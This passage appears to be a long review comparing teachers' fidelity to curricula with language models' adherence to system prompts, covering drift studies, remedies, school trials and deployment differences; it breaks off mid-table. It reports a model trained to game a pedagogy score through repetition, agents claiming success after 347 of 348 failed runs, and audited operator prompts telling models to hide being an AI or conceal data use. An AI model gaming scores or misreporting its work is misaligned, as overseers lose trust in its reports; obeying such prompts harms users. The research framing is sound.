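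The tutors' text was harder at each higher level, as intended, with advanced tutors averaging 12 to 17 points below beginner tutors on a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text. Over the nine turns, the text generally got longer and harder at every level, and the gaps between levels narrowed. Even the advanced tutors' average was suitable for Spanish schoolchildren, so the prompt had probably failed to produce advanced text before any drift began.

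The researchers call this alignment drift and acknowledge that the simulated student may have caused some of it. The student's prompt described it only as a learner of Spanish, without giving a level, and was the same in all three conditions. If the "beginner" wrote fluently, a tutor that adjusted to its partner would move towards the same middle level whatever its own prompt specified, as a human tutor might reasonably do. Repeating the study with a student that reliably writes like a beginner would show whether the tutor was adjusting to the student or no longer following its instruction.

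*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvolIF, a benchmark that measures how long a conversation can last before a user would give up. The simulated user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds or alters requirements. The conversation ends when the model fails three turns in a row. Ten models each attempted 150 conversations.

GPT-5 lasted longest, averaging 19.3 turns, of which 14.1 met every requirement. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 16.4 turns, with 11.4 fully correct, and Llama 4 Maverick averaged 8.1, with 3.9 fully correct. GPT-5's longest run of fully correct turns averaged 8.8. After a failed turn, no model got the next one right more than 30 percent of the time.

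That recovery rate understates how well models recover. A model that succeeds on every turn until the three failures that end the conversation gets a recovery score of zero, and short conversations count as much as long ones in the average. A requirement that was too hard on one turn may also apply on the next and cause another failure. So the low rate doesn't show that one mistake causes another, although that could plausibly happen if a model copies the pattern of its earlier replies.

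### Repeating the instruction

The simplest remedy is for the operator's software to repeat the instruction near the end of the model's input. Kutomanov describes two studies of this. In MMMT-IF, models answered questions about images while users added up to six formatting requirements. Three models followed 81 percent of the requirements at the first turn and 64 percent at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised adherence by 22.3 percentage points on average. In a 2026 study by Mittal, models had to follow formatting rules while working on a second, harder task. A reminder at the end often brought adherence back to between 90 and 100 percent.

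A reminder may help less with a system prompt, because the requirements in MMMT-IF were scattered through the conversation and the reminder also gathered them in one place, which a system prompt already does. A reminder is still the cheapest thing for an operator to try. A 100-word reminder adds 100 words to each request if the software attaches it only to the latest message, whereas repeating a 5,600-word prompt doubles the instructions the model has to process. Given the measurements of decline, the rules most worth including are probably those that go against the model's habits.

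Some tutoring systems give the model a new instruction at every turn. Adak and colleagues describe one in which the software uses the conversation so far to select the next teaching step from a chart. The model only has to carry out that step, such as asking for the student's reasoning, and doesn't have to remember a general policy. Adak and colleagues warn that this structure doesn't guarantee the right step.

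### Giving the system prompt more weight

An operator that runs the model on its own computers can also change how it chooses words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every candidate a score. SyRuP, a method from Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, takes the ten highest-scoring candidates and recalculates their scores as

new score = s + 0.05r + 2(s − s₀)

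where s is the model's ordinary score, s₀ is its score when a neutral placeholder replaces the system prompt, and r comes from a small added network that has learned to estimate how well a token fits the prompt. The last term favours words that the system prompt made more likely.

Suppose a tutor's prompt says to withhold answers, and the model is choosing the first word of its reply. "The" scores 10.0 with the system prompt and 10.2 without it, while "What" scores 9.6 with it and 9.0 without it. The model would normally write "The" and perhaps go on to give the answer. Leaving out r, the new scores are 10.0 − 0.4 = 9.6 for "The" and 9.6 + 1.2 = 10.8 for "What", so the reply starts with a question.

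On a benchmark where a language model rates replies from 1 to 5 against varied system prompts, the method raised the average from 3.25 to 3.95 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 3.91 to 4.32 for one with 8 billion. On a multi-turn test in which the user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt, it raised the smaller model's success rate from 6.5 to 25.0 percent. Putting symbols around the system prompt to make it stand out lowered the rate to 5.0 percent.

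SyRuP takes 2.18 times as long per token, mainly because the model has to run a second time without the system prompt, but it needs very little extra memory. The larger obstacle is that it requires access to the model's internal states, which operators don't get when they rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether the method slows the decline in adherence over a long conversation.

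### Further training

Training changes the model itself, so it doesn't lengthen the prompt or slow replies. According to Kutomanov, AdvancedIF used reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting a whole list of criteria, and the model's score rose by 6.7 percentage points. The benchmark includes both system prompts and requirements that users set over many turns, but one overall gain doesn't show whether the model improved specifically late in a conversation or throughout.

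Whoever trains the model, usually the developer, must provide suitable examples, a dependable way to score replies, and checks for the kind of damage that training on tutoring dialogues caused.

### Checking each reply

A second model can read each draft before the user does and either send it back or choose the best of several. Kim and colleagues tested choosing the best of several drafts as a comparison for their own method, and found that it raised the average rating from 3.25 to 3.60 for their smallest model and from 3.91 to 4.04 for the largest. The operator pays for every draft, including the discarded ones, and users wait longer.

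Sending drafts back takes fewer resources, but false alarms add up. Suppose a tutor follows a rule in 900 of 1,000 replies and the judge from SEQUOR checks them. In the researchers' check, that judge caught 98.8 percent of violations and wrongly failed 11.5 percent of compliant replies, so it would send back about 99 bad replies and 104 good ones. An unnecessary rewrite does little harm if the new reply is also good, but with 20 rules and a separate chance of a false alarm on each, the judge would send back most good replies. The 98.8 percent figure also overstates how well the judge would catch ordinary violations, because a model had written the violations in that check to break the rule on purpose. Wen and colleagues found judges much weaker at spotting violations in ordinary replies.

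Ordinary code is more dependable when a program can check the rule. The Spanish tutors had an instruction to use only Spanish, but some added English translations and one occasionally switched to Chinese. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan ran a language detector on every reply and had the model rewrite it if any sentence was in English or Chinese. This check works as well at turn 50 as at turn 1 because it doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. However, the detector couldn't keep the Spanish at a beginner's level.

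### Different causes of decline

Pupils in the QUASAR lessons pushed for easier work, and their teachers gave way partly because they found it hard to watch children struggle. The users in SEQUOR didn't push the model. They asked a fixed series of ordinary questions whatever it did, and adherence still fell. Real users who beg for the answer may well make it fall faster.

Text length explains only part of the decline. In a study by Wang and Sun that Kutomanov summarises, models read a stream of updates to named values and had to report the latest value for each name. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated. It also fell when the researchers increased the number of names but kept the text the same length. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy dropped from almost 100 percent with two names to below 5 percent with 46. This suggests that similar pieces of information interfere with one another. A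 conversation in which a user keeps revising requests would create more interference than an equally long one on a single subject.

A teacher's decline also tends to last longer than a model's. A teacher who has stopped using part of a programme will probably leave it out next week too, since she brings the same habits to the next lesson. A model that has drifted by turn 50 starts its next conversation with the system prompt and none of the earlier exchange, unless the product carries notes over. Operators may rarely see the problem if their users send only five messages, and those whose users stay for an hour could miss it if they test only first replies.

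This is why coaching has no direct counterpart for an operator. A coach tries to change how a teacher will teach later lessons without the coach there. A correction to a model, like the one that worked in Shin's file-checking sessions, lasts only until the conversation ends.

Reminders seem to help models more than they help teachers. The teachers who had weekly interviews presumably still knew what the plan said, yet they carried out less of it than those who received full support. A model often resumes following a rule as soon as it is repeated. An operator can also start a fresh conversation partway through with a short summary, which a teacher can't do with a class, though the user may then have to repeat whatever the summary left out.

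## When departing from the plan helps and when following it harms

Reminders, coaching and reply checks all bring a teacher or a model back to the written plan. They are worth using only if following the plan gives better results than departing from it. Education researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether it does, and a few have run experiments on the question.

### Lethal mutations and mutual adaptation

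In 1996 the psychologists Ann Brown and Joseph Campione wrote about "lethal mutations", changes to a teaching method that destroy what made it work. One method that concerned them was reciprocal teaching, in which pupils take turns leading a group through a text by asking questions, summarising, clarifying and predicting. Some classes kept these four activities as a routine but no longer used them to understand what they were reading.

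Supporters of strict fidelity worry when teachers change a programme. A trial tests a programme as the teachers in that trial delivered it, so a teacher who changes it is using a version nobody has tested.

In the 1970s, Paul Berman and Milbrey McLaughlin studied federally funded school projects for the RAND Corporation. They found that projects tended to take hold where the school changed its practice and also changed the project to suit its circumstances, which they called mutual adaptation. Paul LeMahieu of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching later argued for "integrity" of implementation over fidelity. *Studying Implementation Within a Continuous-Improvement Process* quotes his definition of integrity: "do what matters most and works best while accommodating local needs and circumstances".

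How strictly to follow a plan may depend on the programme. The Carnegie Foundation's *Fidelity of Implementation* describes a short online exercise that teaches students to see ability as something they can develop. The software fixes every step and no teacher has to change a lesson, so strict fidelity makes sense. A surgical checklist also has fixed steps and takes about 90 seconds, but it often requires staff to stop deferring to the surgeon in charge, and each hospital has to work out how to achieve that. Most school programmes are more complicated, since they require teachers to learn new skills and schools to find time for them.

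Boylan (2025), in *Implementation in Mathematics Education*, distinguishes two meanings of fidelity. Fidelity to the design means carrying out the activities with the materials and for the time planned. Fidelity to the theory means preserving the process through which those activities should help pupils. A class that goes through the four steps of reciprocal teaching without thinking about the text is faithful only to the design. A teacher who drops the summaries but gets pupils arguing about what the author meant may still be faithful to the theory. Brown and Campione's worry therefore supports fidelity to the theory more than it supports a ban on changes.

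But designers can be wrong about why their programme works. They might credit the discussion when most of the benefit comes from the extra reading. A teacher who follows their theory might then cut reading time to make room for more discussion, and pupils would lose the part that helped them. Following the design exactly avoids this mistake because it preserves the useful part whether or not anyone has identified it.

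### How much fidelity pupils seem to need

Hill and Erickson (2019), in *Using Implementation Fidelity to Aid in Interpreting Program Impacts*, examined recent trials that had randomly assigned whole groups, such as schools. They compared the level of fidelity reported for each trial with whether the trial found a detectable effect on pupils. Higher fidelity was associated with better results.

In *Why Evidence-Backed Programs Might Fall Short in Your School*, Hill (2021) reports that across 72 studies, programmes with low fidelity had few positive effects, but those with moderate fidelity did about as well as those with high fidelity. In an interview for The Learning Professional's *What Works?* (2020), Hill gives the number of studies as 76 and says that moderate and high fidelity produced positive outcomes at about the same rate. This fits Durlak and DuPre's finding that programmes often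 work at around 60 percent implementation.

The review's fidelity levels came from the researchers who ran the trials. They measured fidelity in different ways and may have looked harder for poor implementation when a programme failed. Fidelity scores also usually penalise a thoughtful change as much as a forgotten step. Moderate fidelity may have been enough because teachers dropped what mattered least, or because good changes made up for harmful lapses, and the review can't distinguish between these explanations. Better fidelity also doesn't guarantee a benefit. AERA's *Special Issue of Educational Researcher Examines the Nature and Consequences* (2019) states that implementation quality only partly explains null results.

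Comparisons within programmes show a weaker link. The Iowa Reading Research Center's *Research Article of the Month* (2024) summarises a review by van Dijk, Lane and Gage of 50 reading studies. Of the relationships these studies examined between adherence and pupils' reading, 24 percent were positive, 41 percent were not statistically significant and 3 percent were negative, with most of the rest unclear. When researchers measured adherence together with how well the teacher taught, 41 percent were positive. These figures suggest that following the steps helps pupils more when the teacher also teaches them well. They don't show that adherence is unimportant, because many small studies would miss a modest effect.

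A simulation by researchers at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon suggests that small lapses are more harmful. The University of Cambridge's *Poor fidelity may mean effective education strategies never see light of day* reports that every 5 percent of fidelity lost reduced a programme's effect by 5 percent. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions about what lost fidelity does, so real trials are better evidence on whether the last few steps matter.

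A model may cause harm even if it follows most of its prompt. Lessons in a school programme often reinforce one another, so pupils may lose little when a teacher skips one. But a prompt may have only one rule that protects customers' addresses, and a model that ignores it could reveal them.

### Fidelity first, adaptation second

The most useful experiments compare strict fidelity with structured adaptation, in which teachers may change a programme within limits. Kim, Burkhauser and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Structured Teacher Adaptations to an Evidence-Based Summer Literacy Program* makes this comparison using READS, a programme that aims to keep children reading over the summer. Near the end of the school year, teachers give six lessons on a routine for understanding a book. Families attend an evening event, and over the summer the children receive books matched by computer to their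 reading level and interests.

The trial took place in 27 high-poverty elementary schools in North Carolina, all of which had used the standard version the year before. The researchers matched schools by poverty and test results, then randomly assigned them to repeat the standard version or adapt it. Teachers using the standard version followed scripted lessons on six consecutive school days. In the 13 adapting schools, teachers studied the reasoning behind each part of the programme, reviewed their school's earlier results and agreed on changes as a team. They could change how they taught the lessons, but they could not drop a core component, and children still had to learn to use the reading routine by themselves.

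Nine of the adapting schools changed the timing of the lessons, for example by teaching one or two a week. Teachers in 11 schools altered the computer's book lists, and they moved 109 children to a different reading level. Eight schools added an event in the autumn. When the children returned from the summer, those in the adapting schools scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in reading comprehension than those in the standard schools. In four earlier experiments, READS itself had improved comprehension by an average of 0.06, so the adaptations seem to have added more than the programme usually achieves.

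The groups differed in more than permission to make changes. The adapting teachers met the researchers three times, starting in November, while the others had a single two-hour training session shortly before the lessons began. Many adapting teachers also took on extra work, such as phoning families. A comparison group with the same meetings but no freedom to change anything would show how much the adaptations contributed. Fidelity to the core components was high in both groups, so the result does not support simply leaving things out.

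Every school had already used READS for a year, so this comparison can't show whether that year was necessary. *Scaffolding fidelity and adaptation in educational program implementation* (Quinn and Kim, 2017) examined the question in a randomised trial of a reading programme. Teachers new to the programme learned more and changed their teaching more with the fidelity-focused approach, while structured adaptation worked better for experienced teachers. Pupils gained more from structured adaptation only if their teacher had previously taught the fidelity-focused version.

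This supports having teachers follow a programme closely at first and adapt it later. One likely reason is that a teacher who has taught the whole programme once has seen what each part does and where her pupils struggle. Experienced and new teachers may also have differed in other ways, such as general skill or time at the school, which could account for some of the pattern.

Kim and colleagues describe an evaluation of PALS, a peer-tutoring programme in reading, in which researchers told experienced teachers which activities they could change and which they had to keep. Pupils whose teachers adapted the programme scored between 0.25 and 0.60 standard deviations higher than pupils whose teachers followed it as written. The teachers were not randomly assigned, so the more able or enthusiastic ones may have ended up in the adapting group.

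*Asset-Based Implementation of Structured Adaptations in an Online Third-Grade Content Literacy Intervention* (Relyea, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial covering 95 teachers in 26 schools who taught a reading and science programme online during the Covid-19 closures. Pupils in the adapting group scored 0.07 standard deviations higher in science reading and 0.09 higher in background knowledge. The advantage is small, but it appeared with a different programme and very different conditions.

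The kind of change may also matter. Blakely and colleagues (1987), cited by Kim and colleagues, studied seven education and criminal justice programmes. At a given level of fidelity, additions to a programme were associated with better results, but modifications of its existing parts were not.

### Prompts that fail when the model follows them

These trials started with programmes already supported by evidence. An operator's prompt usually has no such support, and the model can follow it closely while the product fails. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Classes practised mathematics with their usual books and notes, or with one of two chatbots running on GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had a prompt with instructions to give hints without giving away the answer, along with the correct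 solution and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. All three groups then took an exam without AI. The GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower than the students who had never had a chatbot, and the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group.

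GPT Base could have caused the harm while following its instructions, because students could ask it for answers and nothing in its prompt stopped it from giving them. An operator who checked only practice scores would have considered both products a success, although neither improved exam results. The experiment doesn't show which part of GPT Tutor's longer prompt protected students, because the prompt both told it to withhold answers and gave it the solutions. GPT-4 often made mistakes on these problems without the solutions, so accurate hints may have mattered as much as the ban on answers. Scripted prompts can also backfire outside tutoring. In the career-reflection trial, the prompt required GPT-4o to demand decisions, and those demands were associated with greater doubt.

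An operator might respond by defining a measure of good teaching and adjusting the tutor until its score rises. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, tested this strategy in October, though they retrained a model rather than using a system prompt. The model read a short description of a learner and planned five activities. For each activity it made five choices, such as how difficult to make the content and how much support to offer, with four options for each. The researchers scored every choice from −1 to 1 for how well it suited the learner, then averaged the 25 scores.

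A plan can always maximize this average by repeating the single best activity, because the formula scores each activity separately and assumes that the learner stays the same throughout. Suppose that guided practice scores 0.6 for a particular learner and open discussion scores 0.4. A plan with three sessions of practice and two of discussion averages 0.52, but five sessions of practice average 0.6.

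The researchers trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, on the highest-scoring choices for 589 cases, including the 30 out of 2,000 on which Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored lowest. The average score on those 30 cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42. But when 31 educators rated the plans without knowing which had changed, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

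The trained model repeated the same options across all five activities in every plan, even for 200 learners who were not in its training data. It also gave all 200 the same kind of thinking task, repeated practice, regardless of what they already knew. Its score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains elsewhere raised the overall average from 0.30 to 0.42.

Repetition probably explains only part of the fall in ratings. The trained model had also replaced explanations written for the particular learner with stock phrases from its training examples. Educators who complained of monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, but those who didn't gave 3.2, well below the original 4.46. The score was also a doubtful guide to quality before training, since educators had rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans and the eight highest-scoring ones about equally. They gave nearly everything a 4 or 5 in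 that round, which would have hidden small differences. The study did not test whether the new plans affected how much students learned.

The researchers changed the formula so that the learner progressed during the sequence. Repetition was then no longer the best strategy in most cases, but the formula still scored the trained model's plans slightly higher, 0.34 compared with 0.27. An operator who turns "adapt to the student" into a checklist and scores each reply separately could have the same problem, because a tutor can pass every check while giving a student the same kind of help twenty times in a row.

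### Prompts that work against users

The operator of a tutoring product presumably wants its students to learn, even if the prompt serves students badly. Other prompts contain instructions that users would object to if they could read them. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the prompts of 88 commercial products, taken from online collections of leaked or published prompts. A language model picked out passages that might protect or harm users, trained annotators screened its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions, counting a passage as working against users only if all three agreed.

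They found at least one such instruction in 34 of the 88 products. One prompt told the model never to say it was an AI. Another told it to work the user's personal information into its replies without revealing that it was doing so. A third told it to refuse to discuss emotional topics, and to offer no guidance or support if the user persisted. The experts considered some other instructions a grey area, including "Never end or suggest ending the conversation."

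These instructions are a small part of the prompts. The audit assigned 2,420 labels, of which 74 marked something harmful to users and 2,346 marked something protective, and 87 of the 88 products had at least one protective instruction. The share of products with a harmful instruction fell during 2025, from 67 percent in the first quarter to 29 percent in the last. Lin and colleagues examined only the text of the prompts, so the audit doesn't show how often models obeyed these instructions or whether anyone came to harm.

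Some of the labels are open to dispute. The most common problems, affecting 18 percent of products, concerned users' control over what the AI does. They often involved coding agents and other autonomous tools instructed to carry out planned steps without asking first. Some users may choose such a tool because they don't want to approve every step. That preference is a weaker justification for concealing from users that their data is being used.

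A higher adherence score can mean a worse product for prompts like these, as it can for the billing assistant that ignored emergencies. Developers' rules already require a model to disobey some of these instructions, but they don't clearly cover all of them.

### When a model's departure is defensible

A departure is easiest to defend when it serves the operator's evident purpose and the operator can see that it happened. Suppose a homework helper's prompt says never to give the final answer. A pupil works through 3x + 7 = 22, gets x = 5 and asks whether that is right. Taken literally, the rule stops the model from confirming it. But the rule exists to make pupils do the work, and this pupil has done it, so confirming the answer is faithful to the prompt's purpose.

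An instruction's purpose is often less clear. If a shop's prompt says not to estimate delivery dates, telling a customer that parcels usually take three days might seem helpful. But the shop may have written the rule because its couriers are unreliable, because earlier estimates led to complaints, or because its lawyers asked for it. The model can't determine which, and an estimate could defeat any of these purposes. It should follow the rule and tell the customer that it can't give a date.

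Departures need to be visible because even a sincere reading of a plan's purpose can be wrong. Researchers learned how Ms Jones had misunderstood "student centered" only by observing and interviewing her. In the READS trial, each school submitted its planned changes, and the researchers later confirmed which ones it had made. A deployed model could likewise flag a departure in a log, noting the rule and its reason for departing from it, so that the operator could approve the departure or rewrite the prompt. The operator would still need to read a sample of unflagged conversations, since models can misreport their own conduct.

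Neither condition justifies disobeying an instruction that works against users. The purpose of "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" is clear enough, and a model that tells a tired user to go to bed defeats it. Such a departure protects the user from the operator, so it has to be justified by what users are owed, ideally as set out in rules that the developer has published and the operator has accepted.

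Many operators would reply that they need predictability more than judgement. They have to test a product before release, explain it to customers and take responsibility for what it promises. Lin and colleagues mention a customer service chatbot that invented a refund policy. A tribunal found that the company had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. A model guessing at the company's purpose might treat a more generous refund as good service.

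Predictability also helps operators improve their prompts. Bastani and colleagues could learn from comparing two prompts because each chatbot broadly followed its prompt. If GPT Base had withheld answers without being instructed to, students might have learned more, but the researchers would not have discovered that the prompt was harmful. The READS schools had a similar reason to start with the standard version, which gave teachers results to use in planning their changes.

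This reply is most convincing for rules about money, privacy and identity checks, and for output that another program has to read. It is weaker for tutoring and counselling, where no prompt can anticipate every situation. An operator would probably be more surprised to see a tutor refuse to confirm a pupil's correct answer than to see it make an exception and confirm it.

Operators can get some of the benefits of both strict and flexible prompts by stating which parts are fixed, as the READS researchers did. A tutor's prompt might say that the model must never solve a problem the student hasn't attempted, but may choose between a question, a hint and a similar example. The operator could begin with a stricter version, read the conversations, and then loosen the rules that caused trouble. The school trials don't show that this would work with a model, but an operator could test it by randomly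 assigning users to the two versions and comparing their results. The operator would learn from the strict period but the model would not, so the operator would have to add to the prompt the kind of lessons a READS teacher learned in her first year.

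## Which classroom conditions do not hold for a model

Teachers carry experience from one year to the next without anyone writing it down. Curriculum researchers take many facts like this for granted because they hold for almost every teacher. When one of these facts does not hold for a model, a prediction drawn from classrooms may no longer apply or may reverse, though a few predictions become stronger.

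### One model in a thousand classrooms

Ms Atwell and Ms Jones planned their science lessons together and still taught the same unit differently. AI products vary less because many operators build on the same few models, so a fault in one model can appear in all its deployments at once.

Suppose 1,000 schools each run a homework helper, and each helper has a 5 percent chance of starting to give away answers in a given month. The long-run average is 50 failures a month, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so the number usually falls between 36 and 64. If every failure has the same cause, such as an update to the model all the helpers use, then none fail in 95 percent of months and all 1,000 fail in the rest.

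Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the failures of any two helpers have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where n is the number of helpers and p is the chance that each one fails. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 7 to 23, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 69. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by comparing a few schools, but across a thousand it makes a bad month much worse.

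Teachers' failures aren't fully independent either, since teachers use the same textbooks and watched similar lessons when they were pupils. But a thousand teachers don't all change how they teach overnight. Failures across AI products aren't perfectly correlated, because operators' prompts differ, though some prompts overlap heavily. Patsakis and colleagues found that 54 percent of the five-word sequences in the prompt for RooCode, a coding agent, also appear in the prompt for another, Cline. Heavy overlap is expected there because RooCode is an open-source offshoot of Cline, but the figure for Tencent's CodeBuddy was 50 percent.

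Shared faults also make switching less useful. A parent unhappy with one teacher can ask for another, but a pupil who changes apps may get the same model. Researchers call this reliance on one system algorithmic monoculture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the concern that one model's errors become perfectly correlated across the institutions that use it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that trying another institution then protects people far less than it would if errors were independent.

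When an operator uses a second model to check the first, choosing one from a different company only partly helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors correlate, especially among larger models and those from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is.

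In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to face rejection everywhere. They find the objection that it is worse from an informational perspective more compelling. For example, Penuel and colleagues learned what the isopod unit left unclear by comparing two teachers who had read it differently, and they would have seen only one reading if one model had taught every class.

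Classroom research may therefore help predict how often models fail on average, but not how many deployments will fail together. Sharing a model also makes repairs easier, because a developer that fixes the model fixes every homework helper at once, while a school system has to retrain its teachers a few at a time.

### Remembering last year's class

A model without memory cannot learn from its earlier conversations under a system prompt the way a teacher learns from the first year with a curriculum. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes agents that resolve a difficult request one day and start from scratch when the same request returns the next day.

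Memory features change this, but some only store facts about the user. According to *PersistBench* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all support memory across conversations and usually seem to add it to the model's context at the start of each one. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the purpose as letting conversations begin from shared context. A tutor that only stores facts about its current pupil can know that the pupil struggled with fractions last week, but it can't use what happened with last year's pupils.

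Other systems store general lessons for use with anyone, which is closer to a teacher's experience. Tablan and colleagues tested one that they had built. Agents handled 97 simulated banking requests four times each, with about 700 policy documents to search. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule for the future. With Mistral Large, agents that were told only whether each attempt had succeeded had 1.6 times the success rate of an agent without memory. Agents that saw the correct steps after each failure had 2.6 times that agent's rate. With Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the rate from 24.8 to 39.7 percent.

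The later attempts repeated the same requests, so much of the gain may have come from remembering the answers. A teacher, by contrast, has to apply her experience to each new class. But stored lessons have an advantage over her experience because anyone can copy them. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when it used notes written by Claude, and Claude's rose by 7 points with notes written by Mistral Large.

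Memory also brings back a problem that a model without memory doesn't have. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as scheduling a meeting through a calendar program, then changed the program without announcing it. In one case, they renamed the participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The program still accepted requests that used the old name but saved the meeting with nobody invited.

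| Agent's experience | Success when the documentation left out the answer | Success when the documentation contained it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 88–100% |
| With the current version | 100% | 100% |
| With the version before the change | 23% | 26–49% |

Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 percent of runs, and many repeated the old request even when they could see the new field name. In the runs with complete documentation, they reported success after 347 of 348 failures. Telling them that the program had changed barely helped. Checking the saved result helped, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

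This is a hard case because the researchers designed the changes to produce no error message. It still resembles what happened when Michigan officials read new standards as a description of what they already did. Only training can mislead a model that starts afresh, but a model with memory can also pick up outdated habits from earlier work. The classroom prediction that experience gets in the way of reform therefore applies more strongly as operators add memory.

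Notes about a user can also affect unrelated decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes describing traits such as impatience or a concern with cost, then set tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The models chose worse settings for their tools at rates of 38 to 83 percent, compared with 5 to 12 percent with neutral notes. The researchers had refined the scenarios as a stress test, so these rates do not represent everyday use.

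*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) found that the right amount for an agent to store depends on the model. Condensing the agent's notes into a checklist also removed most of their value, which came from one-off lessons about particular situations. A teacher's experience may be hard to write into a guide for the same reason.

### Running the same conversation again

Nobody could watch one teacher give 3,000 lessons, but an operator can send a model the same message thousands of times and, unless it has promised users otherwise, keep every reply. This makes rare failures measurable. If an AI tutor reveals a pupil's address once in 1,000 replies, 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, because the chance of never seeing it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

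Repetition also lets the operator remove one line from a prompt and see what changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The company had added length limits to its coding agent's system prompt, including a cap of 25 words on text between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and the company withdrew the limits four days after releasing them.

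Anthropic could rerun its first tests as often as it liked, but repeating them would not reveal the problem because they measured the wrong things. A word limit had affected the quality of code, which a check of reply length would not have shown. Schools face the same difficulty when they measure what a programme was supposed to change and miss its other effects.

Reruns are also less realistic for long conversations. A pupil's second message responds to the tutor's first reply, so if the tutor replies differently in a rerun, the recorded message may no longer make sense. The operator then has to test one reply at a time or simulate the pupil, and simulated pupils may not behave like real ones.

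Despite these limits, repetition strengthens the case for borrowing hypotheses from schools, since an operator can test some that would be too expensive to test in schools. But repeating a prompt measures only the variation between its runs. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from experimental data. Two similarly worded prompts could produce lists with little in common, even when each prompt's own lists were highly stable.

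### Small changes of wording

A model's response to a reworded instruction is less predictable than a teacher's. A teacher would probably run much the same lesson whether her guide told her to "ask pupils to explain their answers" or to "have pupils say how they got their answers". This is an inference from the sense-making studies, in which teachers and officials fitted even large policy changes into what they already did.

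In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on close variants of the same task. They wrote nine variants of each of 541 prompts. Some rephrased the request, some added a harmless extra requirement, and others changed the requirement itself, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. GPT-5 scored 95.9 percent on the original prompts but 78.4 percent when it had to satisfy all ten versions, a relative drop of 18.3 percent.

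Part of that fall comes from requiring a model to pass all ten versions of a task. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9 percent chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten only 66 percent of the time. Its actual score was higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. Most models also handled rephrasing well and had more trouble when a requirement was changed or added. The study is therefore better evidence of difficulty with slightly different tasks than of difficulty with synonyms.

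Later studies give mixed results on how much wording alone matters. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes that preserved a question's meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21 percent, and that leading models were sensitive too. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on a general knowledge test by about 2 percent. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled tasks by how exposed they were to automation. With three rewordings of its system prompt, the model gave the same basic label as with the original between 84 and 89 percent of the time, and most of the other labels differed only slightly. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models.

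The largest effects appeared where the prompt left most of the decision to the model. *Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents that had files to work with but no assigned task. In an education scenario, a Qwen model wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 percent of runs under the original prompt. It did so in no runs under one rewording with the same meaning, and in every run under another. Each rewording had only ten runs, but a change from none to all is too large to be chance. Perhaps wording matters most when either response is already likely. The studies used different models and tasks, so they can't confirm this.

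Eliav presented the same rules as formatted lists, plain text, prose and tables, and found no format that worked best across models, so changing the layout isn't an easy solution.

A classroom researcher can usually treat "the guide asked for discussion" as one condition, however the guide worded it, but someone testing a model can't safely do the same. GPT-4o's failure to challenge people in the career-reflection trial is evidence about a prompt that used the words "gently challenging". Before concluding that models neglect instructions about manner, a tester should try several wordings of the same instruction.

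### Replacing the model overnight

Schools lose teachers, sometimes mid-year, but they don't replace them all at once and expect the lessons to continue unchanged. Operators can end up doing roughly that when they change model versions. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, so an operator can't keep using one indefinitely, even if it works well.

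Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured the effect of changing the model while keeping the prompt the same. The models rated how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3. One prompt asked for the rating directly, while the other had the model work through a list of questions about the passage. The table shows how often the ratings exactly matched those of human assessors before and after each model update, on one of the study's two datasets.

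| Update | Direct prompt | Prompt with questions |
|---|---|---|
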